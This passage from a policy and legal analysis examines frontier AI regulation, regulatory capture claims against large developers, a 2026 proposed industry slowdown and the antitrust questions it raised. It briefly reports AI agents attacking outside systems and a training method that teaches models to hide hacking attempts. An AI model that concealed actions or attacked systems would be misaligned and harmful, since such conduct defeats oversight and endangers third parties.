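Licensing combines both problems. A company has to pay for the application and wait for an answer, and an agency that can suspend a license needs some way to stop people from using the model. Something similar happened in the US in June 2026, when the White House put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Paul Lekas, of a software trade group that represents some of the leading developers, said the industry wanted to avoid an "ad hoc process and a one-off license process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

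These improvised licenses hurt the leading developers first, since only they had models that alarmed the government. But those developers could call the White House directly. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the system as "opaque, almost vibes-based". A company without lobbyists would do badly under such a system, and a formal licensing law with published standards and deadlines would probably be fairer to it.

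### What compliance costs, and what privacy law did

Good published estimates of what frontier safety rules cost are scarce. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act covered what the act calls high-risk systems, such as hiring software. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These quality management costs matter most for small firms because they don't depend on how many systems a company sells.

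Complying with frontier rules is a different kind of expense, because it involves few developers and very specialized staff. Twenty experts at $500,000 a year each would cost the $10 million in the invented example, so that figure is plausible for a serious program. It is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model, though it would ruin the company with $20 million in revenue.

The frontier laws are too new to have measurable effects on competition, so people often look for evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors provided advertising, measurement and other tools to more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep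 the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

Critics of AI rules usually cite that result. But the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. Concentration stayed higher only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found larger effects in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Most of the apps that left had few users. The larger loss came from apps that developers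 never made, some of which would have become popular.

The law affected nearly the whole store at once, so the app study had to rely largely on comparing apps before and after it took effect. Google was also removing low-quality apps in those years. The website study is easier to trust because it tracked the same websites every week, but it covers a much shorter time.

Neither result transfers easily to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to small businesses as well as to Google, whereas the heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Small app makers often couldn't afford a lawyer, but any developer that can pay to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can. The GDPR also limited the use of personal data, an essential input for many advertising companies, while a testing requirement doesn't deprive developers of any input.

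Websites may have dropped small vendors because they trusted the large ones to comply and feared being blamed if the small ones didn't, and this part of the story might also apply to AI. A hospital buying an AI model could likewise insist on a developer that had passed an official audit. An exempt start-up would then lose the sale unless it volunteered for the audit and paid the full fixed cost. The exemption therefore helps start-ups only if customers accept it, which a future study of SB 53 could test.

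### What the large developers lobbied for

The leading developers' record on SB 1047 doesn't fit well with the idea that safety rules protect them, which would give them reason to support such rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It got several of the changes it wanted, which mostly weakened the bill, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill when his company xAI was still a newcomer trying to catch up.

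OpenAI's change of position on licensing also counts against the theory. In May 2023, Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, with a much larger business to protect, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have decided that licenses would slow OpenAI more than its rivals, particularly those in China. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Mistral, then a small company, also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, as the fixed-cost argument would predict.

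The details of Anthropic's proposals are more useful evidence than its endorsements. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would ask for low thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* exempted start-ups and very small companies, and the company suggested a revenue threshold such as $100 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). By June 2026 it had raised its proposed threshold to $500 million, which also exempts companies with revenue between those two figures unless they spend heavily on research.

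At the same time, Anthropic asked for more demanding duties. In 2025 it had warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. A year later Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures for the most powerful AI systems". Tougher rules for fewer companies look more like a safety policy than a way to keep out competitors, though Anthropic could meet them more easily than almost any other company.

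The October draft fits a different kind of self-interest, since it would have protected Anthropic from the government rather than burdened its rivals. Safety advocates were the angriest about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that this was awkward for a company known for wanting tough rules. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He said the risk threshold came from California law and probably needed to be reconsidered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and answers that "this looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

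Regulatory capture can mean a rule that keeps competitors out or a rule too weak to restrain the companies it covers. The evidence for the second is better. Large developers have mostly opposed strict bills and asked for changes that weakened them, then supported laws close to what they already did. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June 2026 in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, seems to fit this pattern. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes its first proposal as "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that already has to obey those state laws gives up little by asking for one national version.

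The AI industry and its investors have funded both sides of the debate over safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave large sums to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said it could lead to an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). His criticism is more interesting than most because he would profit from that oligopoly, although he also invests in younger companies.

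*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei published five principles for legislation on November 30 and warned that big tech shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. The revised bill will be a better test of his intentions than the essay. Anthropic would give something up if the bill required licensed evaluators whom developers can't choose, or if it made open release easier by clearly stating what an open developer has to do after release.

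### An anti-monopoly group behind SB 1047

In California, outside organizations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and another was Encode (then called Encode Justice), where Calvin works. The third was Economic Security California Action, which belongs to a national network that campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopoly power. Economic Security California Action later co-sponsored SB 53.

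Its support is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 1047 was simply a gift to the largest developers. The bill's threshold was $100 million in training costs, so it applied to almost no one except companies whose power the group already objected to. People who think large companies get away with too much would naturally want to hold them responsible for disasters they could have prevented.

Other opponents of concentration were divided over the same bill. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised concerns about its effect on open models. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons to let people share their work freely, signed a letter in support. When Khan gave her talk on open weights at Y Combinator in July 2024, her hosts were opposing a bill that an anti-monopoly group had sponsored.

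SB 1047 also contained a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, much like the public option that Narechania and Sitaraman want. SB 53 kept the plan. The law sets up a group of experts to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but this part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

A public cluster could directly offset the fixed cost of safety rules. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 570 H100-type chips running for a year. A cluster of a few thousand chips could therefore offset the cost of the hypothetical duty for several small developers. But training a single model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 of these chips a year, and the leading models now use ten times as much computation.

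## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to slow AI development

When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked for an antitrust waiver, because American antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to slow down together. Such a slowdown works only if they make promises to each other and keep them, whereas each developer can obey a testing law without speaking to a competitor. Within three weeks of the proposal, consumers had sued over the plan and the White House had settled on a voluntary accord that let the companies continue developing AI.

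### From a staff petition to a White House accord

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when its research institute published an essay on AI systems that might design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the institute as expecting that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signers included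 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who later left to start a competitor (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. The essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this, whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants developers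 to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The second step creates the antitrust problem. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so they had begun before Amodei's public request.

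Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The news site Semafor illustrated the story with pictures of Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Negotiations over the bill continued, and the exemption was not yet law in mid-September.

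AI companies themselves also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption is hard to reconcile with the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, though the companies may not all have asked for the same thing.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

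The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary. It overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan but sets no limit on the pace of development. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

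A day later, the FTC confirmed that it would investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of AI agents attacking outside systems. The inquiry is about deception and harm to consumers, so it won't decide whether developers may coordinate. Khan told ABC News to take it with "a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair had said only Trump decides what the FTC does.

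### Why safety is a weak defense in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints and usually apply a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that an agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff may then show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If the plaintiff can't show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

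Courts generally treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, which means that they won't consider a justification. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. Courts are cautious about applying the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, so they might judge a pause under the rule of reason instead, but that wouldn't necessarily let the developers argue about safety.

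The obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous, it reasoned that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and that an exception for every dangerous product would come close to repealing the act. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous therefore has to persuade Congress to grant it an exemption.

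Amodei argues that competitive pressure makes developers careless, so they should coordinate to compete less on speed. He might well be right, but a court could still refuse to consider that argument. The developers would do better to argue that a common standard helps customers compare products or makes them willing to buy AI at all, since those are effects on the market. That defense is stronger for a standard than for a limit on training.

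Felstead thinks a court might rule differently because an AI catastrophe would hurt people who had never bought the product. It might be more lenient toward an outside evaluator's temporary pause than toward a ban on discussing fees. But he thinks a company's lawyers would also consider the years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states that don't have to follow the federal government's lead. They could advise against an agreement even if they expected to win.

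In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from antitrust experts across the political spectrum to a question about safety agreements. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and because it would invite similar claims for other social goals. Another preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep it safe. The Chamber did not publish a count of the answers, and a small group of selected experts can't represent the profession.

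### Three kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Sharing test results carries the least risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026) that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to an exchange like this, and the benefits are easy to explain. A developer that finds that a training method teaches models to hide hacking attempts can warn the others without telling them what it will sell or when. If it also says it will postpone its next release until March, the others could use that information to postpone their own.

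Even cooperation on safety technology can slow the technology down. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the devices, supposedly to help solve smog. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to install them only on agreed dates. The carmakers settled without admitting to breaking the law.

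A common release standard is riskier, since it can keep products off the market. Courts generally accept standards that rest on objective tests and that competitors had a fair chance to influence. But one of the Chamber's experts warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic, so they recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model electrical code. Plastic may have carried real fire risks, but the steel-pipe makers won by only 394 votes to 390, so their recruits decided the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court upheld a plastic-pipe maker's right to recover damages.

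An AI release standard could exclude open-weight models in a similar way. If the largest closed developers agreed to release only models they could later withdraw, and cloud companies adopted that standard, no open-weight model could pass. Testing models with their safeguards removed would also be hard on open developers, but it would at least measure a danger. The case for such a test would be stronger if open developers and outside experts had helped write it.

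Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a release standard that would also trigger pauses. When a model failed a test for a dangerous capability, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models until someone found a way to reduce the danger. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there may be no agreement for a court to condemn. The risk rises if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and is highest if they all sign one agreement. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make such an agreement more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

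A cap on training is the riskiest of the three. If four developers agree to delay training runs that would cost $5 billion each by six months, they postpone $20 billion in spending while customers keep paying for older models. None of them has to worry that another will release something better because it kept training. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no company would lose by being careful, but a plaintiff could quote the same words to describe the benefit of joining a cartel.

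### What the Buist plaintiffs have to prove

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want triple damages and an order stopping the coordination. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a slowdown harms people who pay for AI, presumably because subscribers get less improvement for their money.

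The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Stan quotes them describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because *Professional Engineers* rejected public safety as a justification for restraining competition.

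Older law gives them some support. In 1939, in a case about film distributors, the Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to take part in a common plan, even if they never meet to agree on it. Public statements can therefore count as evidence of a conspiracy. But saying that AI ought to slow down isn't the same as promising to slow down, and no executive has publicly named a limit on training or a date before which the companies won't release something. Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together, but he might have meant an illegal cap or a shared safety test.

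The request for a waiver is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies have a right to petition the government, even for laws that would hurt their competitors, and antitrust law generally doesn't punish them for it. A careful company might ask for a waiver because it doesn't want to break the law. The plaintiffs will probably find stronger evidence in the weeks of work before the essay, if the court lets them see the companies' documents.

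The plaintiffs also have to show that the slowdown harmed them. Since the essay, Anthropic has released a stronger public model, Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison in early December. It might have been better still without an agreement, but they would need evidence of what customers missed. A weak case can still discourage safety talks, because the defendants have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages long before a trial.

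### Routes short of a general exemption

Several legal tools could make some cooperation safer without exempting the whole industry from antitrust law. Felstead's March article covers most of the tools in this table.

| Route | What it would give the developers | Would it protect a cap on training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of one specific plan | Only to a degree, since customers and states could still sue |
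| New guidelines on collaboration | General examples of what the agencies would accept | Only to a degree, for the same reason |
| Information-sharing shield, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law | Immunity for exchanging warnings and defenses | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single rather than triple damages for qualifying research ventures | No, because it excludes limits on output |
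| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense in court for actions taken under an agreement that officials supervise | Possibly |
| A law that sets the limit itself | A duty to obey instead of an agreement among competitors | Yes |

A business review letter suits a narrow plan such as sharing test results. The companies describe what they intend to do, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently plans to object. In 2000, the department approved a plan by an electric-power research institute to share information about cyber threats. These letters can take months, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" answers. But the agencies can work faster. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within a week.

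Guidelines would help more companies at once. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines even though he distrusts the request for an exemption. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry on the subject, and several commenters had asked them to protect safety work.

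The 2015 cybersecurity law already protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, which might include some findings about AI hacking. Felstead wants Congress to add AI risks explicitly. He would also amend the research law to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output that reduce a specific danger. That amendment comes closest to the narrow waiver Amodei wanted, and its effect would depend on who decided whether a danger was real and when a limit had to end.

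The Defense Production Act puts officials in charge from the start. The president has to find that there is a threat to national defense, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials take part in the meetings, and the companies have to keep records. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic. The procedure seems a better model for an agreed slowdown than a private deal with an antitrust waiver. But it depends on good-faith supervision by an administration that has called the companies' request moat-digging.

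Hanley and Rao, of the Open Markets Institute, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they would let safety talks continue and propose a structure for them "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Such talks don't need an exemption, because competitors in other industries regularly meet under existing law. A lawyer usually approves the agenda and stays in the room, and an outside body collects any sensitive data. Although these arrangements would not permit a training cap, frontier developers could use an evaluator in this way and publish its safety findings, so that smaller companies would learn of a danger at the same time.

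If Congress itself set a limit, developers would not need to agree on one. Congress took this approach with tobacco. In 1969, cigarette companies offered to jointly stop advertising on radio and television if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971, without giving the companies permission to coordinate. The ban also saved established brands a large expense and made it harder for a new brand to become known, so a law can solve the antitrust problem and still favor incumbents.

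Amodei moved in this direction on November 30, when he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human help. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps on its own. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. If Congress wrote the speed limits into law, the waiver would matter much less, and the debate would shift to how high the limits should be and whom they should cover.

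### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Bedoya's main objection is economic. In a post on September 13, he wrote that the request deserved deep skepticism because of "the economics of the industry and the threat they face from open models". He called talk of extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" that companies were using to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies" (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*).

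A slowdown would seem to make the threat from open models worse, and the cartel would soon collapse if its competitors could overtake it. Suppose the best open model is three months behind, as Raschka estimated in December. If the leaders halve their pace and the open developer keeps its own, the open developer gains half a month of progress every month and catches up after six months.

Bedoya's suspicion makes more sense if something also holds open developers back. Amodei's proposals on chips, distillation and testing might do that, and slower progress at the frontier would leave open developers less to distill. The leading companies would also save money on training and could use the savings to cut prices. Officials should therefore judge the waiver together with the other rules the same companies are asking for.

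Anthropic responds that it tries to write proposals that slow the frontier developers and help their smaller competitors. In a post archived by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic cites the small-company exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 as examples, and says the company has asked the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. This response answers the charge of crushing start-ups better than the charge of forming a cartel, because a cartel can overcharge everyone else even if it restrains only its own members.

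Jensen Huang spoke against slowing down two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Nvidia had signed the July letter on open weights, and a training cap would probably reduce its chip sales. Parekh agreed with Huang, but most other leading executives sided with Amodei. Open-weights advocates could object without sharing Huang's business interest, because if the leading developers agreed on what counts as safe to release, open developers would have to follow a definition that their competitors had written.

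Dave Karpf, a critic who often dissects essays by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but drew the opposite conclusion about who should respond. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay the sale. He also doubted Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by a company can find problems but has no power to impose fines.

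The point about selling shares is less telling than it seems. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that raises that much has promised its investors growth, with or without the sale. Karpf's argument about penalties is harder to answer, and Amodei partly concedes it in his November principles, where he asks for evaluators and speed limits in law.

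The Republican objections combine distrust of regulation and collusion. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a sincere company might need both, because an agreement wouldn't bind companies that refused to join it. A cartel would want both for the same reason, so the request alone isn't enough to establish the motive. Wright links to a post by David Sacks as an example of the warnings about regulatory capture. Two weeks later, Sacks welcomed the White House accord and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. His two positions are consistent if he opposes limits on development, since the accord has none.

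### Could Khan's theory replace an agreement?

Supporters of a slowdown reply that one company can't slow AI development alone. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to decide anything. No developer paused when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, which looks like this for two developers, with invented profits in billions of dollars.

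| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A races | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful. An agreement could let each earn 10, provided each could check that the other was keeping it. This is much the same problem as in Armstrong's race model.

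Khan suggested another option on September 13. The FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and she argued that a developer may break that law if it does something dangerous knowing that its competitors may have to do the same. She cited *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision. Keppel sold penny candy in packages where a few pieces hid a penny, so a child who found one got the candy free. Other manufacturers thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, but they lost sales if they refused to copy the scheme. The Court let the FTC stop a company from forcing its competitors to choose between losing business and "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

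Keppel's competitors were in a prisoner's dilemma much like the one AI developers face, and the government got them out of it without letting them agree on anything. In the invented example, a penalty of more than $4 billion for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the other developer did. Racing would then earn less than $10 billion against a careful competitor, and less than $2 billion against another racer, compared with $4 billion for caution. If the FTC caught only one racer in four, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion.

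The FTC's actual powers are much weaker. When it finds an unfair method of competition, it normally orders the company to stop and can't fine it for what it has already done. A company that disobeys the order faces penalties of a little over $50,000 per violation. Each day can count as a new violation, so a single continuing violation comes to less than $20 million a year. Penalties can be much larger when there are many violations. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. An order would work poorly on a company that expected to win the AI race before it had to pay the first penalty.

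Speed is also a problem. Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within the next 6 to 12 months, while the FTC's monopoly case against Meta took almost five years, from December 2020 to November 2025, and the agency lost. The FTC could ask a court for a temporary order, but it would have to persuade a judge to apply a 1934 case about candy to a technology on which experts disagree. Appeals courts in the 1980s also became wary of letting the FTC condemn conduct that broke no other antitrust rule.

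The theory works best against specific careless practices. By 1934 most people agreed that companies shouldn't teach children to gamble. Most AI developers would probably agree that nobody should test hacking agents in an insecure environment without monitoring them, as OpenAI had admitted doing. The FTC could order every American developer to take the same basic precautions, so that no developer would gain by skipping them. The theory is harder to apply to speed, because a company that trains a better model sooner is doing what antitrust law usually encourages, and *Keppel* offers no way to decide how much speed is too much.

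So Khan's approach could remove some of the pressure to cut corners, perhaps more fairly than an agreement among the leading developers would, but it couldn't easily provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If AI's abilities are dangerous even in the hands of careful developers, somebody has to set a limit, and Congress is better placed to do that than a court. Khan also wants Congress to legislate. In the same post, she noted that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, which would put some pressure on developers in the meantime.

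An FTC order would also do little to slow a Chinese developer. The agency might stop an American cloud company from hosting a reckless Chinese competitor's model, but it couldn't stop the competitor from training the next one in China. The waiver has the same gap, since it would cover only companies in democratic countries. Amodei's third step, an understanding with governments such as China's, is meant to fill it.

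## Where the three groups act together and where they divide

Bedoya, Huang and Karpf all objected to Amodei's plan for an agreed slowdown, but separately and for different reasons. Bedoya feared a cartel, while Huang runs a company whose dominance in chips the Justice Department is examining. Besides reaching the same conclusion, allies would sign the same letters, share staff and money, or accept something they dislike to help each other. Antitrust progressives and AI ethics critics do much of this. Open-weights advocates have worked with both, though mostly on statements that required little of anyone.

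### Two statements on openness

The broadest of these is Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on October 31, 2023, the day before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. Its 1,821 signers argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that governments could concentrate power by rushing into the wrong regulation.

About a quarter of the first 82 people on the list worked for Mozilla or for organizations that build, host or fund open models, such as Mistral, Hugging Face, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Several well-known AI ethics critics also signed, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini, whose research had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. None of the 82 gave an antitrust organization as an affiliation.

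The signers acknowledged "different, and sometimes divergent, perspectives", including on how developers should release open models. They asked for investment in research, public scrutiny and lower barriers for new companies, but didn't ask any company to publish its weights or any government to drop a particular rule. Kak could therefore sign alongside two of Meta's leading researchers without endorsing how Meta treats personal data.

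In early 2024, NTIA asked for public comments on open weights, and Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organized a joint letter. Its signers wanted Congress and the White House to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. The letter had nearly 50 signers, according to APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*, a repost of a PC Mag article.

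One signer, Accountable Tech, connects all three groups. In 2021 it asked the FTC to ban surveillance advertising as an unfair method of competition, the legal theory Khan later applied to reckless AI development. In 2023 it co-wrote the "zero trust" program with AI Now, and it signed this letter with EleutherAI. But the letter asked only for caution about regulation. The civil liberties groups that wrote to NTIA were already worried that companies might close their models later, which the letter's signers couldn't prevent.

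Mozilla also gathered economists and other experts for its *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. The statement argues that open systems can increase competition when they lower the cost of entry and work with other products, a claim that both Khan and followers of Bork would accept.

### Shared people and money

The antitrust progressives and the ethics critics have closer ties. Whittaker, like Kak and West, advised the FTC under Khan. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies, started in 2022 with money from the Economic Security Project and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. The Economic Security Project's California branch later sponsored SB 1047.

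The Omidyar Network has also funded the Open Markets Institute. In October 2025, Omidyar joined Mozilla's foundation and eight other funders in Humanity AI, a $500 million program to give the public more influence over AI. A foundation can support groups that disagree, so shared funding doesn't prove that the groups coordinate. But it does make it easier for their staff to meet and to raise money for joint campaigns.

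Some open-weights advocates also have a history in antitrust. Luther Lowe spent years at the review site Yelp campaigning against Google's treatment of competitors, and now runs public policy at Y Combinator. In a launch announcement from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, he asked for policies that let young companies compete fairly. According to Newcomer, the new trade association that opposed a ban on Chinese models includes leaders from Yelp and from Proton, an email company that has sued Apple over its app store. These companies have their own grievances against dominant firms, so they can want Khan's remedies without accepting her wider political theory.

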